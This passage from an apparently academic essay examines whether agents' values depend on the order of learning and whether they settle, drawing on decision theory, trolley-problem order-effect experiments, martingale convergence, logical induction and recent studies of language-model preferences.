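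A catch-all needs a utility as well as a probability. Karni and Vierø (2016) model agents who expect discoveries and assign utility to consequences they can't yet imagine. Their model can represent hope or dread of the unknown, but it doesn't specify how an agent should value a particular discovery once it is made.

### Two discoveries in either order

Suppose an agent discovers two possibilities, $C$ and $D$, and gives each a fifth of the total probability when it appears. If $C$ comes first, the agent lowers its probability from 0.20 to 0.16 when $D$ appears and gets 0.20. If $D$ comes first, $C$ ends with 0.20 and $D$ with 0.16. The original possibilities share 0.64 either way. Each step obeys reverse Bayesianism, yet the agent's final beliefs depend on the order of discovery.

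The dependence on order disappears if the agent sets each new probability relative to the original possibilities. If it makes $C$ and $D$ each a quarter as probable as the original possibilities combined, both end up with probability 1/6, whichever it learns about first. Reverse Bayesianism permits this policy but doesn't require it.

The rule for utilities has the same gap. A listener who knows only folk songs might score them at 1 and always score a new kind of music one point above her previous favourite. If she hears jazz and then opera, she scores jazz at 2 and opera at 3, but if she hears opera first, the scores are reversed. She satisfies the rule because she never changes an old score, yet her final values depend on the order in which she heard the music.

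Dietrich's model excludes this listener because it gives an agent one set of preferences for each state of awareness, however the agent reached it. The model therefore assumes, rather than proves, that order doesn't matter. Hidden attitudes of the kind Mahtani describes could explain why it wouldn't. If the agent had probabilities and utilities for $C$ and $D$ all along, and each discovery only brought them to mind, it would reach the same state in either order. Evidence that came with the discoveries wouldn't change this, since conditionalization doesn't depend on order either.

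### Values in the way a mind divides possibilities

All these rules treat the utilities as the values and the list of outcomes as a description. Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that people's values are partly in the list. Her opening example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer believes in the dietary laws, but she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy when she plans lunch. The question affects what she eats, since she might choose something else if she asked whether to have spicy food.

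Aronowitz calls an agent's division of its options and outcomes for planning its *state space*. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's state spaces contain information about values that isn't in the rewards they currently respond to.
2. This information has intelligible causes, such as a person's past, culture or language.
3. If state spaces merely reflected explicit values, we could derive them from those values and the person's circumstances.
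4. For people, we can't.
5. So the best explanation is that state spaces are part of the basis of valuing.

She contrasts people with a robot that has to get out of hedge mazes quickly. Its designer fixes the reward and then picks the simplified map that gives the best plans for the least computation. A robot that trims the hedges would need a map that shows their heights. We could guess each robot's job from its map, but the map adds nothing to the robot's values, because the designer derived the map from those values.

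Aronowitz's evidence about people comes mainly from research on how they divide what they see into events. In one study she cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event began. French speakers were more likely to press it when something changed direction, which fits the French habit of using a new verb at that point. This supports the claim that current rewards don't determine people's divisions. It gives much less support to the conclusion that the divisions are values, since marking changes of direction more often doesn't show that French speakers care more about them. Aronowitz also says she knows of no study of cases like Masha's, in which past values survive in present divisions.

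We can also infer little from an agent's state space about what the agent is for or against. A hunter and a conservationist may both divide a marsh by where the birds nest, though one wants to shoot the birds and the other wants to protect them. Aronowitz can accept this, because she claims only that a state space narrows down the possible values and that explicit rewards matter too.

The consequences of Aronowitz's view are clearest when someone's categories conflict with their explicit values. Hamza always picks the option he thinks is best for birds, but he sorts windows into single- and double-glazed, even though he knows the coating matters more to birds. On the usual view, he fully values birds and has made a mistake. Aronowitz thinks that if he consistently fails to draw the distinctions that matter to birds, he is ambivalent about birds, and could become consistent by changing either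 his categories or his explicit values. Zaid doesn't care about birds, but picks up his bird-loving brother's categories by habit. She thinks this gives him some reason to start caring, though she isn't sure others will find this intuitive. It is hard to see why the habit would give him a reason if he would have picked up a hunter's categories just as easily.

If Aronowitz is right, an agent can't change how it divides up outcomes and keep all its values, even if it carries every utility over. Even the weaker claim that an agent can't plan around a difference it doesn't represent challenges the idea that an agent has one fixed set of values and merely re-expresses it in each new model. For example, before the novelist considered that praise might be merely polite, she had no way to seek sincere praise over polite praise.

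She may already have had a value that her utility function left out, like the doctor who always cared about felt pain. A disposition to feel cheated by polite praise would be a hidden attitude of the kind Mahtani describes. This defence of fixed values is plausible for politeness, because she already understood sincerity and kindness separately. Mahtani doesn't extend her account to radically new concepts or transformative experiences, and in those cases it is much less clear that the new values express any earlier disposition.

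## Experiments on the order of moral learning

Researchers can test whether order matters by showing people the same moral cases in different orders and comparing the judgments they reach. Most of these experiments use two versions of the trolley problem. In *Switch*, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In *Push*, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of the boxcar, killing the hiker.

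Most people approve of flipping the switch but not of pushing the hiker. A traditional justification is the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. The hiker's body stops the boxcar, while the person on the side track plays no part in saving the five.

People who consider Push first tend to condemn it and then judge Switch more harshly. Those who consider Switch first tend to approve of it but still condemn Push, so they need a principle that separates the two cases. If people choose principles to fit judgements they have already made, two people who know the same cases could hold different principles because they considered the cases in a different order, which would be path dependence on a small scale.

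### Philosophers' judgements and principles

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave cases like these to professional philosophers and two groups of non-philosophers. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. At the end, they said whether killing one person as a means of saving several is better than, worse than or the same as killing one as a side effect.

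The order of the scenarios affected all three groups' ratings by similar amounts. Of the philosophers who saw Push first, 73% rated the two actions the same, compared with 54% of those who saw Switch first. For philosophers with a PhD who worked on ethics, the figures were 75% and 50%, according to Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (2011).

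The order of the cases also affected which principles the philosophers endorsed. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% endorsed the doctrine of double effect if they had seen Switch first, but only 46% if they had seen Push first ($p = 0.02$). The split was 70% to 28% when the order of a second pair of cases favored the same answer as the first. These cases were about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl.

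The 42-point gap calls for some caution because Schwitzgebel and Cushman hadn't predicted that the order of the moral luck cases would affect a principle about means and side effects. Their other results on principles were mixed. Among philosophers, order affected a principle about moral luck but not one about the difference between acting and failing to act. Among non-philosophers, it was the other way round.

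In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a larger study to see whether the effects would persist under better conditions. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone saw Switch. Half also saw Push, and the other half saw *Drop*, in which the bystander pulls a lever that drops a person through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path.

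| Case | Average rating if first (7 is worst) | Average rating if second | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

Participants' ratings of each case moved towards their rating of the case before it, and ratings of Switch moved most. Participants rated Push and Switch the same 45% of the time when Push came first and 24% when Switch came first. They rated Drop and Switch the same 70% of the time when Drop came first and 46% when Switch came first.

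But this time the philosophers' principles didn't shift as predicted. The doctrine was endorsed by 59% of those who saw Switch first and 62% of those who saw Push or Drop first. The confidence interval for the predicted effect runs from −12 to +6 percentage points, which excludes the 16-point effect found in the first study. Non-philosophers' endorsement moved in the opposite direction from the one predicted, from 51% with Switch first to 58% with Push or Drop first, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman have no explanation for this.

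Unlike the first study, the second left out the cases about luck and omissions, added others, and told half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers both saw Push under the original conditions and hadn't heard of the earlier research. They endorsed the doctrine at almost the same rate in both orders (55% and 54%), but with so few participants, an effect of 16 points could easily go undetected.

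This failure matters more than the success with the ratings. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood, whose criticisms Schwitzgebel (2015) answers, point out that most of these experiments ask for a rating after each case. Participants who rate Switch second have therefore already seen Push, unlike those who rate it first. Their ratings may differ because they have learned something from Push, but path dependence requires a difference between people who have learned the same things. Participants answered the question about the doctrine after they had all seen every case, so it is the better test.

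Schwitzgebel replies that experts are unlikely to have learned anything from two short stories that would justify changing their minds. That is plausible for people who have taught the trolley problem for years, but less so for the non-philosophers, who may never have wondered what makes pushing different.

### Expertise, reflection and familiarity

Nothing Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried reduced the order effects on the ratings. Of the philosophers in the second study, 77% already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine, 40% said they had a stable opinion about them, and 20% claimed expertise. Each of these groups shifted at least as much as other philosophers. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two cases the same rose from 26% when Switch came first to 56% when it came second. Among the remaining philosophers, it rose from 42% to 52%, but the difference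 between the groups could be due to chance.

In the reflection condition, participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and the instructions asked them to think of arguments on both sides and of other versions of the case. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, instead of 49. They also rated the two cases the same less often (39% against 54%), but order made as much difference as before, though a minute and a half is very little time for reflection.

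Another part of the study comes closer to a change of ontology, because it describes the same outcomes in two ways. In the scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 of them, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. The risky programme was chosen by 79% of philosophers when the description counted the people who would die, and by 32% when it counted the people saved. Anyone can translate one description into the other by subtracting from 800, so people's preferences can change with the description even when they could translate perfectly between the two.

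Participants also saw a similar problem about a nuclear accident with the opposite wording, and their second answers shifted towards the option that the first wording favoured. This is evidence against the suggestion that people sensibly read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", because if they did, the wording should have had the same effect on the second answers as on the first.

A later comparison of moral philosophers and laypeople gives slightly more support to the idea of moral expertise. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post by the researchers, concludes that philosophers might at best be better at ignoring certain irrelevant factors in certain circumstances.

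The philosopher Regina Rini finds it strange that experts show order effects at all. If someone asked Peter Singer whether it is consistent to save a drowning child nearby and do nothing about global poverty, she argues, he would remember his answer from over forty years of writing about the problem, and no earlier question could change it. Rini suspects that the philosophers whose answers shifted had no settled view, which would be harmless if they didn't rely on such judgements in their work. Order effects were no smaller among philosophers who claimed stable opinions, which counts against her, but she replies that people may be reluctant to call their professional opinions unstable.

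Schwitzgebel agrees with his critics that one session probably has no lasting effect on a philosopher. He thinks the judgements are unstable, so that one order could sway a person one way today and a different order could sway them the other way next month. Such instability is a problem for theories that rest on those judgements. But the order effects are weak evidence of path dependence, because if each one fades, the order in which a philosopher first met the cases may make no difference by the end of a career.

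### Why Push affects Switch more than the reverse

Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) argue in *Order effects in moral judgment* that, in earlier experiments, order changed people's judgement only of actions they normally accept, and only when the case immediately before was one they reject. If the rejected case must come immediately before, a few unrelated cases in between would remove the effect, which would be hard to reconcile with a lasting change in values.

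Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, tested the asymmetry on 172 people in Britain, after excluding 25 who rushed, failed a simple logic question or didn't finish. The dilemmas put three people in danger instead of five, and participants rated whether the bystander should act from 1 (certainly not) to 6 (certainly). Ratings for Switch averaged 4.40 when it came first and 3.51 when it came after Push, a drop of about 0.63 standard deviations. Ratings for Push averaged 2.40 when it came first and 2.45 when it came after Switch.

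They explain this by the causal structure of the two cases. In Switch, diverting the train saves three people and separately kills one. The three would still be safe if the train broke down just before it reached the one, so a person can think of Switch as saving people or as killing someone. In Push, the death is a step in saving the three. Push makes people think of killing, and they can carry that thought over to Switch. Switch makes them think of saving, but they can't think of Push as a rescue without also thinking of the death.

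Several of the theory's predictions held up. In a case that Wiegmann and Waldmann call *PosPush*, the bystander saves three people by pushing them off the track, and the train then kills someone further along. Ratings of Switch rose from 4.28 to 4.69 when it came after PosPush, although this result was borderline ($p = 0.07$). Push and PosPush didn't affect each other, despite being rated about two points apart, because each draws attention to a different effect.

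The pattern also held in a larger experiment without trolleys, with 532 participants after exclusions. In one story, a shark threatens three swimmers. In one version, a bystander can save them by shooting a man so that he falls into the water and the shark eats him. In the other, the bystander can make a noise that sends the shark towards a fourth swimmer. Ratings of cases like the noise dropped from 3.87 to 3.33 when they followed cases like the shooting. Ratings of cases like the shooting hardly changed with the order (2.60 and 2.69). The result was similar when the two cases came from different stories.

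A rival explanation is that people are sure about Push and less sure about Switch, so their ratings of Switch change more easily. To test this, Wiegmann and Waldmann raised the number of people saved to 1,000, which brought the ratings of Push near the middle of the scale and those of Switch closer to the top. If the rival explanation were right, judging Switch first should now have changed the ratings of Push. It didn't, and judging Push first still lowered the ratings of Switch.

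The causal theory can't explain everything, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that Push and Drop both seemed less bad after Switch. The theory predicts no change in either case, because the victim's body stops the boxcar in both. The effect on Push was only 0.18 standard deviations, and an experiment with 172 people would miss an effect of that size nearly four times in five. Probably Push and Switch each affect how people judge the other, but Push affects Switch much more than Switch affects Push.

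### How long a changed principle lasts

The order of learning can have lasting effects only if the changes that cases produce last. Horne, Powell and Hummel tested this over several hours in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015). They used a principle that most people say they accept: when lives are at stake, people should use "whatever means necessary" to save as many as possible. The counterexample was *Transplant*, in which a person must decide whether to take one patient's organs to save five others. Almost everyone thinks taking the organs is wrong.

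In the first experiment, 195 people recruited online judged six short stories. The last story was Transplant for one group and a story with no moral content for the control group. Both groups then used an unmarked slider to rate their agreement with the principle, which was hidden among other statements, and 67 people returned about six hours later to rate it again. The Transplant group's agreement was lower than the control group's by 0.79 standard deviations at first and by 0.59 after the delay.

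People might have given the same rating later because they remembered the first one. The second experiment therefore included groups who rated the principle only after the delay. Of the 373 people who started, 117 remained in the final analysis. The table shows how often a randomly chosen member of the control group would agree with the principle more strongly than a randomly chosen member of the Transplant group. If Transplant had no effect, this would be 50%. (The figures for the first experiment are conversions from standard deviations and assume bell-shaped ratings.)

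| When participants rated the principle | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 71% | 82% |
| About six hours later, for the second time | 66% | 80% |
| About six hours later, for the first time | – | 67% |

The last row is the best evidence that the change outlasted the session, but it comes from 53 people ($p = 0.03$). It is also weak evidence that part of the 80% came from people repeating themselves, though the two Transplant groups didn't differ reliably after the delay. About two thirds of participants never came back, but Horne and colleagues found no clear difference between the first ratings of those who returned and those who didn't.

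It is less clear that anyone's values changed. Horne and colleagues think most people took "whatever means necessary" to include killing an innocent person, but concede that some may not have. Those people would be like the novelist who had never considered that praise might be merely polite. When they read Transplant, they would have realized what the sentence covers and rejected it because of values they already had.

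The experiment also compares people who saw a counterexample with people who didn't, so it doesn't test the effect of order. Neither does a result in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study. After seeing Push and Switch, 60% of non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 50% after Drop and Switch, even though the doctrine treats Push and Drop alike. Both results suggest that the cases people see shape their principles, but someone who sees the missing case later might still end up with the same principles.

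### Testing whether lifelong values depend on order

All of these experiments are short, and participants learn nothing new in them about how the world works. They make it plausible that the principles people form from cases can depend on the order in which they see the cases, although the most direct evidence for this didn't replicate. They can't show whether a lifetime of learning would leave two people with different values. The online samples are another weakness. Byrd, who published a 2025 experiment on the order of reflection tests and thought experiments, found alarming differences in data quality between online participant pools.

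The order in which philosophers first met the trolley cases may have shaped their views. In the *Loop* case, the side track curves back towards the five, so the trolley would still hit them if the one person's body didn't stop it. Many philosophers think turning the trolley is permissible in this case. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's account of the 2012 study, the philosopher Mike Otsuka suggests that they may think so because they first met Loop alongside a case like Switch. When he gave students a case like Push and then a looping case, most of those with an opinion said that killing the one was wrong in both. But he had no comparison group, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman saw no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions when they took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem.

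A proper test would have to teach people something substantial. Suppose a university randomly assigns students to take a course on animal minds and then one on ecology, or the same two courses in the opposite order. A student who first learns that fish may feel pain might come to see a lake as a collection of individuals that can suffer. A student who first learns how populations depend on one another might see each fish as a replaceable part. After both courses, the researchers would ask everyone about conflicts between the two ways of thinking, such as whether to poison an invasive fish to save a native one. (The ten-week neuroscience course in the experiments on free will was long enough to teach something, but that study didn't vary the order of the material.)

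The researchers would need to ask again after six months and after several years. If each group at first leans towards its most recent course but the groups later agree, order has only a temporary effect. If individual students keep changing their answers but the groups have the same average, the students' judgements are unstable in the way Schwitzgebel describes. A gap between the groups that doesn't close would indicate lasting path dependence. Some students should answer only at the end, as in the second experiment by Horne and colleagues, because students who answer repeatedly might keep the gap open by trying to agree with their earlier answers.

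The study would need about 790 students at the last survey to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If only a third stayed to the end, as in the experiments with Transplant, it would need to start with about 2,400.

The hardest part would be checking that both groups finish with the same world model. An exam can show that they make the same predictions about fish and lakes, but they might still divide the world differently, one group into animals and the other into populations. In that case the order of the courses would have changed their models as well as their values, and the difference in values wouldn't be path dependence in the strict sense.

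## Whether values settle or keep moving

Two students who take the same courses in different orders might each have settled values by middle age and still disagree for life. Their values might also keep changing as long as they keep learning, even if every change is tiny. The values of the agent that weighed warmth against quiet never settled, because its steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up without bound.

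That agent had to keep turning back, because its weights couldn't leave the range from 0 to 1. With three outcomes, values can go on moving in the same direction forever. Suppose a town planner can build a library, a park or a theatre. Because utility has no fixed zero or unit, a single angle $\theta$ describes everything about her preferences among the three (unless she is indifferent):

$$U(\text{library}) = \cos\theta,\qquad U(\text{park}) = \cos(\theta - 120^\circ),\qquad U(\text{theatre}) = \cos(\theta + 120^\circ).$$

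At $\theta = 0$ she likes the library best. The park becomes her favourite once $\theta$ passes 60°, the theatre once it passes 180°, and the library again after 300°. If the $n$th refinement increases $\theta$ by $1/n$ radians, $\theta$ completes its first full circle after 301 refinements, its second after about 161,000 and its third after about 86 million. Her values never settle, but by the ten-thousandth refinement each change is less than 0.006°, and anyone who looked only at recent changes would think her values had stopped moving.

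With steps of $1/n^2$, she turns about 94° in total and does settle, but by then her favourite has changed from the library to the park.

The planner drifts because her steps of $1/n$ never cancel. If steps of these sizes alternate in direction, their sum converges to $1 - 1/2 + 1/3 - \dots \approx 0.69$. If a fair coin flip determines each direction, the sum also converges with probability 1, because the squares of the steps add up to a finite number.

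### Estimates of a fixed quantity

An agent that is estimating something can't expect its next update to raise or lower the estimate on average. Let $X$ be a fixed quantity between 0 and 1, such as how good an outcome really is, and let $V_n$ be its expected value given the first $n$ pieces of evidence. Then the agent's expectation of $V_{n+1}$, given those $n$ pieces, is $V_n$. If the agent expected its estimate to rise, it should have raised it already. A sequence with this property is a *martingale*.

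A theorem of Paul Lévy implies that $V_n$ converges with probability 1 to the expected value of $X$ given all the evidence the agent will ever have. This limit need not equal $X$.

To see why, suppose a gambler buys a ticket worth $X$ whenever the estimate is 0.4 or lower, and sells it when the estimate reaches 0.6. She gains at least 0.2 on each round trip and can lose at most 0.4 on a ticket she never gets to sell. Because the prices are fair, her expected profit is zero, so the expected number of round trips is at most two. The same argument works for any other pair of prices. An estimate between 0 and 1 that never settled would have to cross some gap infinitely often, which has probability zero.

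We can also limit the number of large changes. Because the agent can't predict their direction, the cross terms average to zero when we square the total change, so

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} E\big[(V_{n+1}-V_n)^2\big] = E\big[(V_N - V_0)^2\big] \le \tfrac14.$$

The last step holds because no quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance above 1/4. Each change of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such changes is at most 25. An estimate that starts at 0.5 and moves up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, until it reaches 0 or 1, makes exactly 25 such changes on average.

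This is the best general guarantee that values settle, but a change of ontology can break most of its assumptions.

| Assumption | How a change of ontology can break it |
|---|---|
| The agent estimates the same $X$ throughout | "Temperature" splits into two quantities, and the agent has to pick one |
| $X$ has fixed bounds | The agent discovers a catastrophe far below its old scale, and rescaling changes the old scores |
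| The agent has probabilities from the start for everything it might learn | Columbus gives no probability to a new continent |
| The agent conditionalizes and keeps all its evidence | The new model can't express a distinction that the old evidence relied on |
| The agent's probabilities are right about how evidence arises | The truth is something that none of its hypotheses describes |

The last assumption matters even without a change of ontology, because "with probability 1" refers to the agent's own probabilities. The agent in the earlier example wants to be in room A, where a light shows red 60% of the time, and not in room B, where it shows red 40% of the time. Suppose the agent is certain that it is in one of these rooms, but the light it sees actually shows red half the time. It puts the odds that it is in room A at $1.5^k$ to 1, where $k$ is the number of red observations minus the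 number of non-red ones.

With a light like this, $k$ behaves like the lead in a game of fair coin tosses. It returns to zero infinitely often and passes every number in both directions. When $k$ reaches 12, the agent is over 99% sure that it is where it wants to be, and when $k$ falls to −12, it is just as sure that it isn't. Each time $k$ leaves zero, the estimate jumps from 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.4, so it changes by 0.1 infinitely often, which is impossible under the agent's own theory.

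Values can settle without a fixed $X$, since any martingale between fixed bounds converges. But the wine student who practises in order to like wine expects her taste to rise with each tasting, so it isn't a martingale. It could still settle if it only rose and had an upper limit, but she would need a reason to think it had one.

### Settling in different places

Lévy's theorem applies to each sequence of evidence separately and doesn't imply that different sequences lead to the same limit. For example, suppose a listener's tastes follow a model called Pólya's urn. She starts with a weight of 1 on jazz and 1 on opera. Each evening she picks one at random, in proportion to the weights, and adds 1 to its weight. Jazz's share of the total is a martingale, so it settles with probability 1, but the share it settles at is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If she picks jazz on the first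 evening, there is a 75% chance that jazz ends up with more than half. Two such listeners who already knew both kinds of music well, and learned nothing from the evenings, could have the same world model and permanently different tastes.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues study convergence in a reasoner that doesn't know all the consequences of its own beliefs. Their *logical inductor*, defined in *Logical Induction* (2016), assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as it computes. We can treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss.

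Each probability then converges. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) sketches the proof, in which a trader would become infinitely rich if a probability never settled, much as the gambler would if the estimate kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6. The limits are also consistent with one another, so a statement never ends up more probable than something it implies. But the theorem puts no limit on how long convergence takes. Garrabrant and colleagues note that somebody could wreck an inductor's beliefs on day 23 and it would still count as a logical inductor.

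Some statements are undecidable, meaning that the reasoner's axioms neither prove nor disprove them. Their probabilities can't approach 0, because a trader could then buy tickets that pay 1 if the statement is true at prices of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, risking at most 1 in total for unlimited possible winnings. The trader can't do this if the price stays at 0.3 or 0.6, because each ticket adds that much to the amount at risk and no proof will ever settle the bet. So two inductors may converge to different probabilities for the same undecidable statement.

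An agent that values diamond may face a similar question about whether carbon-14 counts, if nothing it could learn would settle the matter. Two agents could then stop changing their minds, agree about all of physics and still want different things. The comparison with logical inductors is limited, though, because a logical inductor's language already contains every statement it will ever consider, so it deals with new proofs but never with new kinds of things.

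### Regular and chaotic reflection

According to one proposal in AI alignment, an agent can think about its own values in two ways. In *regular reflection*, the agent is unsure which values are right and resolves the uncertainty much as a Bayesian learns facts, so the order of steps doesn't matter and the values converge. In *chaotic reflection*, the agent has many local rules, including rules for changing rules. It finds some of them unsatisfactory and tries to make the whole set coherent, and the result depends on which rules it applies first.

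Suppose a man wants to be honest and kind, and when the two conflict he follows whichever has won more often before. If his first conflict is over whether to tell a friend that his haircut is bad, he chooses kindness, and precedent then favours kindness even when he is a witness in court. If he appears in court first, he chooses honesty, and he later tells his friend the truth about the haircut.

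The man's values settle immediately, but other rules about which rules to follow could keep values changing forever. A woman who puts her friends first might conclude that she should be impartial and, once impartial, conclude that she has been neglecting her friends.

According to the proposal, even an agent that achieves regular reflection will have started with chaotic reflection. One reply is that the agent might later reinterpret its early steps, so it doesn't have to be bound by where it started or where it happened to arrive. But it would have to reinterpret them using its current standards, which those early steps helped to produce.

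### Values that become special cases of simpler ones

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposes a mechanism he calls *value systematization*. An agent learns to see its old values as examples of a simpler value with a wider scope, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with roughly the same moral intuitions as other people but end up caring mainly about welfare, a value that accounts for many of those intuitions and overrides others.

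Ngo thinks an agent has to balance simplicity against *conservatism*, which means keeping the values it already has. He uses this to question the well-known fear that an AI's values will become so simple that it fills the universe with some tiny, pointless pattern. An earlier version of the AI would find that goal alien and, if it were at all conservative, would resist the change.

But many small simplifications can add up to a large change unless the agent compares each one with its original values, which it can do only while it still understands what those values were about.

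Merging values can't go on forever, since an agent that starts with 20 separate values can merge pairs of them at most 19 times. But Ngo also describes the opposite process, *value concretization*. If an AI values resources in general and then trains only on tasks where money is the sole resource, it may end up valuing money alone. If an agent sometimes widens its values and sometimes narrows them, or acquires new ones from experience, its values aren't guaranteed to settle.

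Ngo and one of his critics disagree about whether a larger world model should change the values an agent already has. The critic imagines an agent that wants a particular gear to turn once a minute. When the agent learns what the whole machine does, the critic sees no reason for it to want anything different, because its model of the gear was already correct. Likewise, an agent that loves two people might start to care about the economy for their sake and still love them exactly as before.

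Ngo replies that the agent's idea of the gear could change in several ways. As the gear wears down and people repair it, the agent has to decide what counts as the same gear. Relativity makes the length of a minute depend on the observer. The agent may also realize that it wanted the gear driving the piston to turn, whichever gear that is. The critic classes the first two as ontological crises and the third as finding out what the agent had valued all along.

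They end up agreeing that a value needn't change if the agent's model is correct at the level the value is about and the value doesn't conflict with any others. This suggests how some values might settle even as our understanding of physics keeps changing. For example, a person who understands her friend well as a person doesn't have to revise her love for him when physicists discover a new particle.

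Ngo and the critic still disagree about how often these conditions hold. Ngo thinks that almost all values concern things much more complex than a gear, and that people want clear answers in cases their old values don't cover. The critic replies that an agent would need a very strong preference for simplicity to give up things it cares about, and that having no values at all would be simplest.

Ngo and the critic also disagree about someone who follows rules such as "don't kill" and "don't lie". The critic thinks her rules already give an answer when they conflict, because she eventually chooses, as if she were adding two utility functions. Ngo objects that the sum depends heavily on details her rules never settled, since she has rarely had to choose between the rules. His objection seems right, and it makes such conflicts a likely source of further change.

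### Discovering values or changing them

Wentworth and Lorell, whose theorem on natural latents appeared above, think people learn about their own values much as they learn facts, with feelings of reward as evidence. Wentworth describes eating escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoying them. When he hears that they are ant larvae, he feels disgusted and thinks less of them. On reflection, he decides that the disgust comes from a built-in aversion to insects and is therefore weak evidence of what he values, so he partly restores his opinion of the dish. Someone might similarly discount a wet pavement as evidence of rain after learning that the sprinklers were on.

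Steven Byrnes objects that learning about something implies there is a fact to learn and that beliefs are getting closer to it. He accepts that desires shift as people learn and think, but doubts that those desires converge on anything we could call a person's values.

Wentworth replies that his claim is about how the brain works. He says the brain models the world as if it contained "my values", and that this model could be wrong. He compares the brain to a program that is certain it lives in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, when its input comes from a webcam. The program would keep trying to locate gliders, which are moving patterns in the game, although there are none.

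If a person's values are a fixed fact, Lévy's theorem gives her reason to expect her estimates of them to settle. If her brain only assumes that such a fact exists, she may be like the agent that was certain it was in room A or room B. She would expect her estimates to settle, but they could keep changing forever.

Even if her estimates settle, other people's may settle on different values. One commenter notes that some people would happily live in a machine that gave them perfect experiences, while others are horrified by the idea. Both groups could have had the same feelings of reward but disagree about which ones to dismiss as errors. Wentworth accepts that the evidence may not resolve such questions even in the long run, in which case the answer depends on what each person's brain assumed at the start.

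### Whether language models are becoming alike

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that large language models with higher scores on a standard test of knowledge had more similar preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices and compared the functions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and −1 when they are exact opposites. They suspect that the more capable models are more alike because developers train them on overlapping data, so the result may not show that values converge as world models improve.

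Part of the increase could come from a drop in noise. Suppose all models have the same underlying preferences, but half of the variation in a weak model's utilities is random, compared with 5% for a strong model. The expected correlation is then 0.50 between two weak models, 0.69 between a weak model and a strong one, and 0.95 between two strong ones, even though the underlying preferences have not converged.

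Later evidence suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026), 20 models chose between tasks and then started on the one they chose. They ranked types of question similarly, with a median correlation of about 0.79 between pairs of models, but for occupational tasks, such as work in real estate, the correlation was only about 0.5 to 0.6. On these occupational tasks, models tended to resemble others of similar strength. If weak models were merely noisier, they should have resembled the strong models more than each other.

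Models are also becoming more alike in other kinds of choice. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares which sentences models and people highlight in web documents. The agreement score was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. The 2026 score is about four times the level between two human readers. But the sentences a model highlights reveal little about what it values.

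Several studies question whether forced choices measure stable values at all:

- *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that preferences between people of different countries can appear when a model has to choose, even if it shows none when it can give a neutral answer.
- Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of their preferences survived, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a factor of 2.47 at the median.
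- Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, made one option better in steps and checked whether a model ever became less likely to choose it. With reasoning switched on, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 passed 58%, 74% and 59% of these tests, so coherence didn't simply rise with size.
- *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) finds that a single ranking predicts 94% of a model's other choices on average, but also reports a gap between such preferences and what models do.

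Trhlik and colleagues' result bears most directly on convergence. When they asked five models for opinions about countries without a writing task, all five favoured richer countries more than they did on average across tasks. Models may therefore look alike partly because they respond similarly to questions asked without a task. Ajayi and colleagues' results concern coherence, which is separate from convergence because two models could share the same incoherent preferences.

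Even with perfect measurements, comparing small and large models wouldn't show how one model's values change as its world model improves. Developers usually train the two separately, often on much of the same text, so the large model doesn't start with the small model's values and translate them into a better world model. Growing similarity between models doesn't show that their values are settling either, because the models could all keep moving through the same cycle of values together.

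Studies that follow one model through training come closer. *Value Drifts* (2025) traces how a model's expressed views change during the later stages of training, for example from a neutral position on ending immigration to support for it. (The paper uses "drift" for any such shift, whether or not it stops.)

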